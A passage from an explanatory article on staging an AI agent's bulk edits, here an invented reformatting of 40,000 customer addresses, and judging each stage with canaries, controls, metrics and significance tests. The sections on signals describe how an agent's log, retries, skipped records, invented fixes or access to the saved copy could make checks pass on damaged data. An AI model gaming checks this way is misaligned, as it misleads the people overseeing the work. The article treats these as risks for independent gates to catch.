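# Deciding when an AI agent's bulk action is safe to widen: promotion signals and automated canary analysis

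## What it means to widen an agent's bulk action in stages

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files and write to databases. A *bulk action* is one operation that an agent applies to many items, such as records, files, accounts or settings. Examples are reformatting every address in a customer table and labeling every open issue in a software project. People have long done such jobs with scripts, and a faulty script also repeats its mistake on every item. But *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), an account of Google's own operations, warns that an agent's failure can reach much further and spread much faster than a human operator's. Meta (2026) expects its restrictions on agents to fail occasionally, and has started to rehearse recovering the datasets that agents may update or delete.

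The usual precaution is for the agent to carry out a small part of a bulk action first, so that a person or program can check the results before it continues. This first part is the *canary*. The canary and the successively larger parts that follow it are called *stages*. The name "canary" comes from the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame them sooner than it overcame people.

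### An invented example: 40,000 addresses

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A retailer keeps 40,000 customer addresses in one table, typed in many styles over many years. It asks an agent with write access to put them all in one format. Before the agent starts, a script picks 400 records at random and locks them. These are the *control*, comparable items deliberately left untouched while the canary is judged. Many engineers call this the *baseline*. The agent takes the other 39,600 records in random order, in stages of 400, 4,000 and 35,200.

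The reformatting drops the apartment number in records where it sits on a second address line, so "8 Mill Lane, Flat 12" becomes "8 Mill Lane". The database accepts the shortened addresses and every write returns success. After the first stage, the agent's log shows 400 records attempted and 400 updated. That night a *downstream job*, a later process that reads what the bulk action changed, prints shipping labels from the table without an error. Some of the parcels reach an apartment block with no apartment number on the label.

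The next step is to promote, hold or roll back. *Promotion* is the decision to go on to the next, larger stage. A *hold* stops the widening and leaves the finished stages in place while someone investigates. A *rollback* undoes the finished stages, which here means writing the old addresses back, and it works only if someone saved them. The choice is based on *signals*, which are measurements such as the share of writes that failed, the health of the label job and the number of complaints. Comparing the canary customers with the control customers helps to show whether the reformatting caused a change in these signals. If undelivered parcels rise in both groups, the cause may be a problem at the courier. If they rise only among the canary customers, the reformatting is the more likely cause.

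A *gate* is a component, separate from the acting agent, that uses the signals to allow or block promotion. The *judge* is the part of the gate that turns measurements into a verdict. In *automated canary analysis*, software compares the canary with the control on chosen metrics and returns the verdict without a person reading graphs. The best-known tool for this is Kayenta, which Netflix and Google built together.

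Splitting the work into batches is not enough to widen it in stages. GitHub's documentation for agent-run workflows describes an agent that labels all open issues in sub-batches, with a timed pause after each one. If the server refuses a request because there have been too many, the agent waits a minute and retries once. At the end it reports how many issues it processed, how many failed and how many it skipped. The pauses limit the load on the server, but an agent that has misunderstood the labelling scheme will still mislabel every batch, and its report will count those issues as processed.

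### How a small first stage limits the harm

The standard arithmetic comes from software releases. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running reliable services, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change in a service, together with its evaluation. The part that receives the change is the canary and the remainder is the control. Suppose a new version fails 20% of the requests it handles. Released everywhere at once, it fails 20% of all requests. Released to 5% of traffic, it does this:

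overall error rate = share of traffic × error rate of the new version = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

So 1% of all requests fail. Google relates this figure to the *error budget*, the amount of failure that a service's reliability target allows. Applying Google's method to an illustrative target of 99.9% success over 30 days gives a budget of 0.1% of the month's requests. With even traffic, a 20% error rate would use up that budget in 3.6 hours. A 1% error rate would take three days, which leaves twenty times as long to notice the fault and withdraw the version.

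Google acknowledges that the model is crude. It assumes uniform load and counts only unavailability, and a footnote excludes incidents such as a data leak. That exclusion matters for anything that writes to customer records, because a customer can retry a failed request but can't undo a leak or restore a destroyed record by retrying.

Dilution also makes the fault harder to notice, because the error rate across the whole service is 1%, which may look like ordinary background noise. Google recommends breaking the metrics down by population, so that operators can compare the canary's 20% error rate with the control's near-zero rate.

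Both effects carry over to the addresses. Suppose the fault strikes 3% of records:

| Stage | Records in the stage | Changed so far | Expected damaged addresses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (canary) | 400 | 400 | 12 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,400 | 132 |
| 3 | 35,200 | 39,600 | 1,188 |

Stopping after the canary limits the damage to about 12 addresses instead of 1,188. But 12 bad rows are 0.03% of the table, so a check on the whole table is unlikely to find them. The canary protects the other customers only if somebody checks its 400 records separately and checks the right thing in them.

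### A release can be withdrawn, a changed record stays changed

A software canary is a new version that serves traffic, and each request it handles gives engineers more evidence about it. If the metrics look bad, they send the traffic back to the old version and the failures stop. Google can therefore describe the risk as limited by how long the canary runs as well as by its size.

A bulk action differs on each of these points. The agent changes each address once, and all 400 writes may finish within minutes. After that, new evidence comes only from whatever reads the records. Stopping the agent or holding the rollout doesn't repair the 12 damaged addresses, and the label job will read them again the next night. A lost apartment number stays lost until someone restores it, even after the monthly error budget resets. Even with a saved copy, a careless rollback could overwrite a correction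 the customer has made in the meantime.

The control is also different, because a software release uses everything outside the canary, while a bulk action leaves fewer untouched records after every promotion. If the script in the example had not locked 400 records at the start, none would be left to compare with after the third stage.

The nearest precedent in ordinary engineering is the batch job, a program that works through a finite amount of data and then ends. *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* (Coucke, Sodt and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google came to treat such jobs as dangerous. A batch job can modify an entire dataset at once. Its output is often the input of another job, so corrupt data can spread quickly through a system and slow repairs. In one of the paper's examples, a job that removes the data of accounts inactive for 60 days could remove every user's data if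 one value in the selection criteria were wrong. Google stopped allowing new batch jobs that touched the whole dataset at once. Because a batch job has no stream of traffic to divide, the engineers divided the users or records instead, for example by running the new version on a tenth of user accounts.

The address example closely resembles this, except that the retailer's reformatting happens only once. Coucke and colleagues mostly have in mind a new version of a job that runs daily or weekly, so if the new version is bad, the previous good one can take over. The reformatting has no earlier version to return to, only the old data.

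*The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes a Netflix incident in which this distinction mattered. A manual fix during an earlier incident had accidentally emptied a data feed for some titles, and playback failed. Nobody had deployed code or changed a configuration, so Netflix's code canaries caught nothing. Engineers quickly restored playback by pinning services to a known-good state, which they could do because Netflix publishes its catalogue as a series of versions. A table that an agent edits in place can't be rolled back this way unless somebody has built that ability beforehand. Amados also notes that data errors may never appear as application errors, which is the retailer's problem with its 400 successful writes.

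### Canarying an agent and canarying what it does

Current guidance on canaries for AI agents mostly concerns new versions of the agent itself. AWS's *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* treats an agent's prompts, tool permissions and decision boundaries as a versioned configuration. A new version starts with 5–10% of traffic, and the team promotes it if the quality metrics are clean. If they are not, an automated workflow should restore the last known-good configuration in under five minutes. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) likewise places a canary stage after updates to models and tool policies, with rollback triggers such as an abnormal pattern of tool calls.

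This is a software canary with an agent in place of the program. It tests whether the new configuration does worse than the old one across the usual run of tasks, but it can't show that a particular bulk action is safe. The retailer's agent might have passed its version canary months ago and worked well ever since, and still drop apartment numbers today, because nobody had asked it to reformat this table before. If a new version is at fault, restoring the old prompt takes five minutes but doesn't fix the addresses the new version wrote. Lonkar (2026) notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that rollback restores configuration but cannot reverse irreversible external actions. The paper's framework covers changes that an agent makes to its own prompts, memory or tools, and Lonkar supports it with proofs and a simulation but no test on a real agent.

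There is less advice on staging the action itself. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the example of migrating 2,000 Python files. It recommends trying the first two or three, refining the instructions based on what goes wrong, and then running the full set. The first few files serve as a canary that a person judges, and the action is then promoted to the full set in one very large step.

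The method suits code well. For example, Anthropic describes how the developer Jarred Sumner used agents to port Bun, a JavaScript runtime, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Before the main run, one agent translated three files by following a written rulebook, and another translated three files as a senior Rust engineer would. A third agent used the differences to write new rules. The trial exposed two critical issues that would otherwise have spread across 1,448 files. Anthropic advises discarding the trial translations, since their purpose is to improve the rules.

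Throwing the files away does almost no harm, because they sit in a separate branch that no user depends on. The retailer's 400 canary addresses, however, are live as soon as the agent writes them. The retailer could imitate a branch by having the agent write to a spare column and running the label program on a copy. Papapanagiotou and colleagues ask for something close to this when they require every system that agents may operate to support a dry run, a mode that predicts an action's outcome without changing anything. Where a faithful rehearsal is possible, it should come first, and it might well expose the missing apartment numbers. But somebody has to change real records and watch the results to find out whether customers complain or couriers give up at the front door.

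Two questions need answers before the retailer's agent goes from 400 records to 4,000. The first is what evidence would show that the first stage went well, since the write log records success either way. The second is who may decide that it did: the agent that made the changes, a separate gate, or a person.

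## Engineering guidance on which signals to trust

The retailer can gather evidence about its first 400 addresses at four points: while the agent writes them, when a program reads them back, when another job uses them, and when a customer complains. The later signals are closer to the harm but take longer to arrive. Most published advice on choosing signals comes from engineers who run web services or data pipelines, so it needs some adapting to fit a one-off change to customer records.

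### Errors during the action

The easiest signal to collect is the share of attempted writes that fail. It detects refused permissions, locked records, values too long for their column and an overloaded database, and it is available while the agent is still working. In the example the rate is 0 out of 400. It would still be 0 out of 400 if the agent had written "8 Mill Lane" into every record, because the database only tests whether it can store a value.

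*Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran* (Arun, 2026) describes how long such a fault can last. A data pipeline at InMarket produced audience counts for advertising campaigns, matching records on a field supplied by an outside ad network. The network renamed the field, and the matching stopped working. The counts were 40% wrong for 11 days, while every job finished without an error and no alert fired. A client noticed because its campaign was doing badly.

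The acting agent has more influence over the failure rate than over the other signals. If its log keeps only the last attempt, a write that failed twice and then succeeded counts as a success. If it skips 50 awkward records in a stage of 400 and reports 350 successes from 350 attempts, the failure rate is still 0%. It can also turn an error into a success by shortening a value until the database accepts it. All of this can happen without any intent to deceive, because retry loops and skip rules are ordinary programming. A gate avoids most of the problem by counting errors in the database's own log and dividing by the planned 400 records.

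Error codes can also raise a false alarm. A web server returns a 404 status code when it cannot find what the client asked for. According to Google's workbook chapter on canarying, 404s may rise because the server has wrongly stopped serving a page or because someone has posted a broken link on a popular discussion board. A gate that counts every 404 as a failure may therefore reject a new version because of a broken link on another site. Google suggests leaving 400-level codes out of the evaluation and adding *black-box monitoring*, which tests from outside whether a particular page that should exist is available.

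Errors from writing to records are ambiguous in the same way. A "not found" error is harmless if the customer closed the account that morning, but if the agent is misreading customer numbers, it should stop. The retailer could run a black-box test by looking up a few known customers after the stage and checking that their addresses are present and correct.

### Correctness of the changed items

A *read-back* fetches each record after the write and compares it with what the agent meant to write. It catches writes that never took effect and values the database truncated. Here it catches nothing, because the record contains "8 Mill Lane", which is what the agent meant to write.

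An *invariant* is a property that the change should preserve. Reformatting may alter punctuation, capitals and order, but every number in the old address should still appear in the new one. A short program that compares the two would flag, in seconds, any of the 12 damaged records whose apartment has a number rather than a letter. The program needs the old values, which are in the copy saved for rollback.

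A matching total is a cruder check, but it is easier to compute. Suppose 60 of the 400 addresses mentioned an apartment before the change and 48 do afterward. The row count is still 400, but the apartment count shows the loss. Totals can miss errors that cancel out. If the agent moved an apartment number from one customer to another, the total would still be 60.

Coucke and colleagues call such totals counters, and they found evidence that watching them for unusual changes could have prevented major issues at Google. They recommend starting with very basic checks, such as whether the job processed at least one row, before looking for the perfect metric. Exact comparisons between runs are often too noisy, so they suggest checking against a range, such as whether a job processed between 10% and 20% of the dataset. They reserve exact matches for jobs that should give the same answer each time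 they process the same data, such as calculating a usage bill for a fixed period. The number of apartments in an address table should also match exactly, since reformatting shouldn't change it.

Slides for a Netflix talk at QCon, a software conference, list similar checks on the company's video metadata: integrity checks, duplicate detection, object counts and semantic checks, which test whether the values make sense. Netflix called these checks *circuit breakers*. The slides recommend giving them on/off switches, adjustable thresholds and exclusions.

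All these checks can finish within minutes of the last write, and some can run before it. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines*, another chapter of the workbook, describes *two-phase mutation*. A job stores its proposed changes in a temporary location, a separate step validates them, and a third step applies only those that passed. The retailer could keep the 400 proposed addresses in a spare column, check the invariant there, and find the fault before anything reads a damaged address.

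The error rate's denominator is the number of records actually checked. Google Cloud's *Data processing services* expresses correctness as the ratio of items with processing problems to all items processed, which gives 12 out of 400, or 3%, for the canary. A program can read all 400, but a person who reads 20 of them at random has about a 54% chance of seeing no damaged address.

Correctness checks miss errors that no one wrote an invariant for. Where no correct answer exists to compare with, Google's pipeline chapter suggests creating *golden data*, such as test accounts whose expected output engineers have worked out beforehand. The retailer could add a few dummy customers with awkward addresses and have a person write the correct result for each.

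How much an agent can influence the checks depends on who writes and runs them. If the agent writes the invariant, it may repeat its misunderstanding, perhaps by treating the second address line as an optional note. Coucke and colleagues advise giving validation read-only permissions when it runs as a separate job. For an agent's bulk action, the saved copy of the old values also needs protection, because an agent that can rewrite it can make any comparison pass.

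### Health of downstream jobs

A downstream job uses the changed data, so it can fail on a problem that nobody wrote a check for. The retailer's label job printed everything without an error because it prints whatever is in the field. Suppose the retailer improves the job to look up each address in a list of valid delivery points, then runs it on all 400 changed addresses. The job rejects 20 (5%).

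This signal is useful, and nobody had to think of apartment numbers in advance to get it. But the job rejected 20 addresses, and the agent probably damaged only 12. Some of the others may have been undeliverable for years. The job would probably reject some of the control addresses too, so only the excess over the control counts against the agent.

The denominator is the number of changed records the job read, which may be far smaller than the number in the stage. If the label job handled only that night's orders, it might read 15 of the 400 addresses. At a 5% rejection rate, there is a 46% chance that all 15 would pass. A gate result of "no label errors among 400 customers" would then greatly overstate how many addresses the job had tested.

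Downstream jobs miss errors that look like valid data. If the agent changed "Flat 12" to "Flat 21" and the building had a Flat 21, the lookup would accept it. The abstract of *Care and Feeding of Data Processing Pipelines*, a USENIX talk by a Google engineer, warns that corrupt output may reach customers and persist even when the programs that serve it report no errors.

Checking each job separately also leaves a gap. In an example from Google's pipeline chapter, one step adds a field for a later step to process, but the later step doesn't expect the field and drops it. Both steps report success, and the user never sees the data. The retailer could have this problem even with a careful agent. If the agent moved every apartment number into a new "unit" column, no information would be lost and the invariant could pass, but a label program that reads only the old column would still print "8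 Mill Lane" without the apartment number. Comparing the printed label with the original address would catch the error.

How soon the signal arrives depends on the job's schedule. The label job runs every night, while an invoice job might run once a month. Coucke and colleagues also consider it a good signal of trouble when a job finishes late or puts unexpected load on another system, even if the job doesn't fail. At Google, a new version of a batch job typically feeds its output to other test jobs for days or a week before it reaches production, while engineers watch for delays and faults.

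The agent has less influence over a downstream job than over its own log, unless it can edit the job or the job's rejection rule. But an agent that sees the rejection messages can pass the check without repairing the damage, for example by filling in an apartment number that exists in the building. The gate should compare any address the agent changes in response to a rejection with the saved copy before counting the rejection as resolved.

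### Complaints by users

Complaints can reveal harm that no program detects. But some customers don't notice the harm, blame the courier or buy elsewhere next time without complaining. Complaints also arrive late, as InMarket's 11 days suggest. The denominator for the complaint rate is the number of customers whose records the agent changed, or better, the number of those who have since ordered something.

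In a canary of 400 that denominator is the main difficulty. Suppose complaints about deliveries normally run at 2 per 10,000 customers a week and the damaged addresses multiply the rate by ten:

expected complaints = 400 × (10 × 2 / 10,000) = 0.8 a week

If complaints are independent of each other, the chance of receiving none is (1 − 0.002)^400, or about 45%. The table repeats this calculation for successive stages.

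| Customers changed so far | Expected weekly complaints at the normal rate | Expected after a tenfold rise | Chance of none in a week after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 4,400 | 0.88 | 8.8 | under 0.1% |
| 39,600 | 7.9 | 79 | practically zero |

A first week without complaints is therefore weak evidence that the reformatting is harmless. It has a 92% chance of happening if that is true and a 45% chance if complaints have risen tenfold, so it is only about twice as likely in the first case. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one complaint after such a rise, the retailer would need to watch about 1,500 changed customers for a week, or the 400 for nearly four weeks. A company-wide dashboard would not help, because expected complaints would rise only from 8 a week to 8.7.

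A single complaint is worth reading. At the normal rate, there is only an 8% chance of getting any complaint from 400 customers in a week, and if one mentions a missing apartment number, a person can find the cause in the table the same day. A rule such as "hold if there are more than three complaints" would ignore that information.

The agent can't easily influence whether a customer gets in touch, but it may influence the complaint count if the company also uses it to sort or answer support messages. The gate should therefore count complaints in the original inbox.

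Measuring what users do often reveals problems faster than waiting for complaints. Netflix chose starts per second, the rate at which viewers start playback, as its main signal for catalogue data because it directly measures the effect on customers. In tests Amados reports, engineers deliberately corrupted the data and sent about 0.2% of global traffic through the validation process. Errors in the canary were ten times those in the baseline, and the system identified the problems in 2.5 to 4 minutes. Netflix's older canary tools needed 30 to 60 minutes.

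Those tests included blocking high-profile titles, which many people try to play, so the signal was always going to be strong. They don't show how the system handles a small error in a film that few people watch, a harder case that is closer to the retailer's. The retailer's nearest equivalent to that signal would be the share of parcels delivered at the first attempt, which should change before complaints do but still depends on how many of the 400 customers order something.

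### What makes a metric fit to judge a canary

Google's canarying chapter says that a metric should above all indicate problems in the service. It suggests starting with the measurements a team already uses for its reliability targets, ranking them by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping the top few, "perhaps no more than a dozen". For a simple web service, Google prefers response codes and response time to processor and memory use. Higher processor use doesn't necessarily harm users, and a check that keeps failing for no good reason leads operators to ignore the canary process or switch it off.

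In *Canary Evaluation (for fun and profit)*, Yakimenko (2020) expresses the same preference with the question "Has user been served a request?" He also recommends considering past incidents and dependent services when choosing metrics. For example, a retailer that once lost postcodes in an import should count blank postcodes after every bulk change.

Google also requires the metric to be attributable, meaning that the change on trial should cause its movements. The chapter uses processor metrics as an example. Machine-wide processor use is a poor metric because other programs affect it. The processor time that the service spends per request is better, and measuring that time only over the period when the service was scheduled to run is better still.

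The retailer can narrow its own metrics in a similar way. The number of undelivered parcels depends on the weather, the courier and the season. The number that the courier returned because of an incomplete address reflects the reformatting more directly. A count of apartment numbers that were in the saved copy and are now missing is more direct still, since only the agent or a customer's own edit could have removed them.

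Canary analysis needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with the control. Google warns that a canary can harm the control, making both worse. If one malformed address from the canary crashed the label job halfway through, customers in both groups would go without labels and the comparison might show no difference. A rule that the job must finish by 6 a.m. would catch the crash.

Google recommends using the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, in the first small stage and leaving metrics that are harder to interpret for later, larger stages. The complaint table supports this ordering, since 400 customers are too few for complaints to be a useful signal and 4,400 may be enough. But crashes and failed requests are a bad match for data changes, which may never cause either. For the retailer, the clearest early signals are the invariant and the label job's rejections.

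### Matching the metric's window to the canary

Google recommends that the period a metric covers be no longer than the canary. Its example is a 30-minute canary that the gate judges by errors per hour. If an unrelated event causes errors shortly before the canary starts, the hourly figure still includes them while the canary runs, and the gate counts them against the new version.

The mistake can also hide a fault. Suppose the agent changes the 400 addresses between 2:00 and 2:10 p.m., and at 2:30 the gate checks for label errors from the past 24 hours. It finds none, because the last label run was the night before and read the old addresses. The gate should accept only results from jobs that started after the last write.

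Release tools assume a steady flow of measurements. Spinnaker is a release system that uses Kayenta, and its *Best practices for configuring canary* calls for at least 50 data points per metric in each run and suggests a three-hour canary as a starting point. At one reading a minute, an hour is enough to collect 50 points, but the retailer's label job gives one reading a night, so it would need seven weeks. For a bulk action, it makes more sense to count records than points in time, and the retailer has 400 records after a single run.

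For systems that process work in the background, Google says a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work, such as the encoding of one video. Its pipeline chapter adds that teams often can't discover problems that affect customers until the complete processing cycle has finished. For the retailer, the fault causes harm between the address change and the parcel's delivery, so the relevant unit is that whole path, which takes several days. If the retailer counted one database write as the unit instead, it would wait less than a second.

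Waiting times add up quickly. Coucke and colleagues allow for the longest time a job might take plus time to verify the result, and for extra safety they consider a full week of runs, including the weekend peak. They calculate that a weekly job needing two successful runs before each promotion takes six weeks to pass through four stages. A retailer with a monthly invoice job might reasonably run the invoice program early, on a copy of the changed records, rather than wait a month for one result.

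### Recent guidance for agents

Cloud providers now publish lists of signals for AI agents, and most of these signals describe the agent's behavior. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends tracking tool calls per session, token usage rate, completion rate, model response time and output quality. Token use and tool calls can reveal an agent stuck in a loop. The retailer's agent would look healthy on nearly all of these signals because it made a normal number of calls, finished promptly and completed 400 of 400.

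The exception is output quality. AWS warns that agents can fail silently and suggests measuring correctness by comparing outputs with known correct answers or by asking another language model to judge them. For the address table, the known answers would be golden data, as described in Google's pipeline chapter. The comparison would help only if the team applied it to the changed records, because a high score for the agent's closing summary would not reveal the missing apartments.

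In AWS's description, a mature team also continuously scores live interactions, with thresholds that trigger a rollback, and tracks business metrics from one agent version to the next. A bulk action needs the same kind of threshold on the records themselves.

This guidance is expert advice. Google's limit of a dozen metrics is a judgment from experience, and its chapter illustrates the method with an application that engineers had set to fail. AWS sells the services its pages recommend. Amados's tests come closer to an experiment, because engineers knew what they had broken and could see whether the canary caught it, but Netflix chose the faults and judged its own system. None of these sources measures how many of an agent's faulty edits each class of signal would catch. The advice to check the data itself rests mainly on incidents such as those at Netflix, where the code canaries missed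 an emptied data feed, and at InMarket, where no job reported an error.

### Few metrics or many

The argument for using few metrics is that each one takes work to maintain and can add noise. Each metric needs a definition of acceptable behavior. Google points out that a strict definition produces false alarms, a loose one lets faults through, and both need revision as the service changes. Each noisy metric also makes a harmless change more likely to fail. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, recounts a "triangle of canarying" (the canary's duration, its size and the choice of metrics) from a talk by Štěpán Davidovič, a Google engineer who had developed the company's Canary Analysis Service. More metrics can make the canary a better predictor, but they can also bring noise and false signals. New Relic advises teams to define and document their metrics in advance, so that nobody picks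 them while looking at the results.

A long list of metrics can also make a gate less sensitive. Spinnaker's guide warns that if one metric in a large group fails while the rest pass, the group still gets a passing score. It recommends marking a critical metric so that its failure alone fails the canary, or putting it in its own group.

The argument for more metrics is that the short list misses some faults. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe outages at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, in which the canary wrote some data in a new format that the old version couldn't read. The old version then failed more often than the canary, so a comparison of error rates would have favored the version that caused the outage. CloudKitchens responded by also tracking its most important operations end to end across services.

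The retailer could see the same reversal. If a new label program handles the reformatted addresses better than the old ones, the canary may show fewer rejections than the control even though some addresses are missing their apartment numbers.

CloudKitchens also ran into the problem that Google warns about. At first, any failed check rolled the release back, so unreliable metrics caused many needless rollbacks. Engineers then divided the checks into levels. A "Debug" check only records its result, a "Warn" check alerts an engineer who decides what to do, and a "Critical" check triggers an immediate rollback. A check moves up a level when it performs well. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the company caught 82% more bad releases, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%.

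That is about 42% more bad releases caught per canary, but it doesn't show how many metrics to use, because CloudKitchens also changed its statistical test and the way it divided traffic over the same months. There may also have been more faulty releases to catch. The company labels some randomly chosen releases by hand and uses a language model to label the rest.

The levels are still a good answer to the dispute, because a team can collect many metrics but let only a few stop a release. They are harder to use for a bulk action that happens once. CloudKitchens improved its checks over thousands of deployments, but the retailer will reformat its address table only once and has no record of which checks raise false alarms.

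The retailer's best checks need much less of that history. Response times and complaint counts vary from day to day, so somebody has to learn what is normal before setting a threshold. But reformatting an address should never remove an apartment number, so the threshold for that check is zero. Google's dozen is a sensible limit for metrics that vary, but a retailer could add twenty exact checks on its records with little risk of noise. These checks still take work to write, and sometimes one will fail when the agent was right, such as when it removes the duplicate from "Flat 12, Flat 12". A person can then look at the record and decide.

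## Statistical theory on comparing changed items with untouched ones

Exact checks, such as the one for missing apartment numbers, need no statistics. But some rejected labels, late parcels and complaints occur every week whatever the agent does, so the retailer has to work out how many of them the reformatting caused.

### Why comparing before with after misleads

Google considers before-and-after comparisons risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. A team that releases on a Monday may end up comparing a business day with a weekend, when people use the service differently. Comparing the rate of rejected labels before and after a change is the obvious method, but it carries the same risk.

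For the retailer, the comparison could make a harmless change look harmful or hide a harmful one. Suppose offices order on weekdays and their addresses fail the delivery-point lookup more often, so the label job normally rejects 1% of weekend labels and 3% of weekday ones. If the agent makes a harmless change on Sunday night, the rejection rate still triples on Monday. If it makes a harmful change on Friday night that adds two percentage points, Saturday's rate is 3%, the same as Friday's.

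A control avoids this because both groups go through the same Monday. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that checks every code and configuration change at the company. When a service runs on many machines, the system can compare changed machines with unchanged ones over the same period, which cancels out daily and weekly cycles. When a service runs on a single machine, there is nothing else to compare it with, so the system compares the machine before and after the change.

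The control group should also be chosen at random. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe canary tests at Netflix that randomly assign users to the new or old version, so that engineers can attribute a difference in performance to the software. Apart from the change itself, two random groups differ only by chance, and probability theory gives the likely size of that difference.

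This reasoning fails if the agent picks its own canary. The first 400 rows of the table may belong to the oldest customers, who signed up through a form with no second address line. The agent could reformat all of them correctly and still damage 3% of the rest. A script should therefore choose the order in which records are changed, as well as the control.

A before/after comparison works only for checks that a program can repeat on old data, and a bulk action makes this easy. The retailer can run the lookup on the saved copies of the 400 canary addresses and on the new versions within the same minute, so differences between weekdays and weekends don't affect the result. If the lookup rejects 8 of the old versions, and rejects the new versions of those 8 addresses plus 12 others, the reformatting caused 12 rejections. The retailer still needs a control for deliveries and complaints, because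 it can't deliver last week's parcels again to the old addresses.

### How to tell a real gap from luck

Suppose the lookup rejects 20 of the 400 canary addresses and 4 of the 400 control addresses. The standard test divides the gap by its *standard error*, the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce:

rejection rate in both groups together = 24 / 800 = 0.03

standard error = √(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.0121

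z = (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.0121 ≈ 3.3

If the reformatting were harmless, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 1,100 trials. That probability is the *p-value*. A result is called *significant* at the 5% level if its p-value is below 5%, which here means a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. This result is significant, so the retailer has good reason not to promote.

The canary has 16 more rejections than the control, but the comparison with the saved copies attributes only 12 of them to the agent. The other 4 arose by chance, because the canary group started with 8 undeliverable addresses and the control with 4. Comparing each address with its own earlier version removes that source of error.

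### When the canary harms the control

Randomness doesn't help if the canary also harms the control, as in the earlier case of the crashed label job. Google notes that the two groups may share databases, networks and other services, and that the effect can even pass through a user's device. The canary's answer to one request may alter the next, which the control then has to handle.

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, measured how badly interference between treated and untreated groups can distort a result. In 2020, streaming services lowered video quality to relieve internet congestion, and measurements showed that it worked. But when the researchers, working with Netflix, capped quality for a random part of the traffic on a congested network, the capped streams had 5% lower throughput and 5% higher delay than the uncapped ones. Both groups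 shared the same links, so the uncapped streams could use the bandwidth that the capped ones freed.

In a laboratory test by the same researchers, a new traffic control method appeared to give 150% higher throughput when a few data flows used it and 75% lower throughput when most did. When all flows used it, throughput was the same as under the old method.

Spang and colleagues separate three quantities. Let T(p) be the average outcome of the changed items when a share p of all items has been changed, and C(p) the average outcome of the unchanged ones:

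measured effect = T(p) − C(p)

spillover on the control = C(p) − C(0)

total effect = T(1) − C(0)

A canary comparison measures the difference between the changed customers and the control, but the retailer wants to know the total effect of the change. Suppose the courier has a desk that sorts parcels with incomplete labels by hand, and normally 1% of parcels arrive late. During the second stage, parcels from the 132 damaged addresses crowd the desk, and 8% of the changed customers' parcels arrive late. The control's parcels wait in the same queue, so 6% of them are late too. The measured effect is 2 points, but spillover has also raised the control's late rate by 5 points, so the changed customers are 7 points worse off than before. The third stage would damage over a thousand more addresses and could make the queue far longer.

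According to Spang and colleagues, only a full deployment can measure the total effect accurately, and nobody would fully deploy an untested algorithm. One of their remedies is to use the steps of a gradual rollout to measure the spillover. The retailer can do this by checking whether its locked control gets worse each time the agent changes more records. The other is a *switchback* experiment, which turns the new algorithm on and off in alternating periods. This doesn't suit a bulk action well, because the agent would have to rewrite the addresses at every switch.

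The retailer can also separate the groups, for example by running the label job once for each group. For pipelines with several steps, Google similarly recommends that the same pool of workers, canary or control, handle a unit of work from start to finish. It also strongly advises running only one canary at a time.

Some sharing will remain, so the gate also needs fixed limits like the 6 a.m. deadline for the label job. KL and colleagues give the example of a service whose processor use must stay between 0 and 90% and error rate between 0 and 1%. They find comparison with a control more useful in practice, particularly for faults that develop slowly and metrics that rise and fall with traffic. Fixed limits suit stable metrics and gross failures.

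In the late-parcels example, the second stage would pass a rule that the canary may be at most 3 points worse than the control, but fail a rule that neither group may exceed 4% late parcels. A snowstorm would also break the 4% rule, so if that is the only rule broken, the rollout should pause while a person looks for the cause.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't prove safety

Suppose the lookup rejects 10 canary addresses and 4 control addresses. The canary's rejection rate is two and a half times the control's, but z is only 1.6 and the p-value is about 11%, so a gate that blocks only significant differences would promote the canary.

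A 95% *confidence interval* is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. Here it runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the reformatting might be harmless, or it might cause about 1,300 extra rejections among the remaining 39,200 addresses. The test found no significant difference because 400 records per group are too few. If the agent's fault raised the rejection rate from 1% to 2%, this test would detect it only about one time in five.

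*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reversing the burden of proof for claims of no harm. Before collecting data, the experimenter declares a margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same". The result supports a claim of no harm only if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of the margin. The guide suggests choosing the margin on a practical basis, such as a service agreement, rather than using a round number.

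For a staged bulk action, a practical margin follows from the size of the next stage:

margin = extra failures the retailer can tolerate / records in the next stage

Suppose the retailer's staff could correct 100 extra rejected labels by hand. The margin for the second stage is then 100 / 4,000 = 2.5 points. A canary with 10 rejections against 4 in the untouched group fails, because the true gap might be as large as 3.3 points. A canary with 4 against 4 passes, because the upper end of its interval is roughly 1.4 points, or about 1.7 by a method better suited to small counts.

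For the third stage, the margin shrinks to 100 / 35,200, or 0.28 points. The locked control of 400 is too small for such a precise comparison. Because the lookup changes nothing, the retailer can also run it on the 35,200 addresses not yet changed, which are as random a selection as the control. If the lookup rejects 1% of both the 4,400 changed addresses and the 35,600 untouched ones, the true gap could still be between 0.3 and 0.4 points. That slightly exceeds the margin, so the retailer would have to accept about 125 extra rejections or add another stage.

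An ordinary gate should fix its equivalence margin before anyone sees the result, because someone who has seen it can choose a margin that lets it pass. Statisticians are now studying margins that people choose after seeing the data, as in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026).

### Comparing whole distributions

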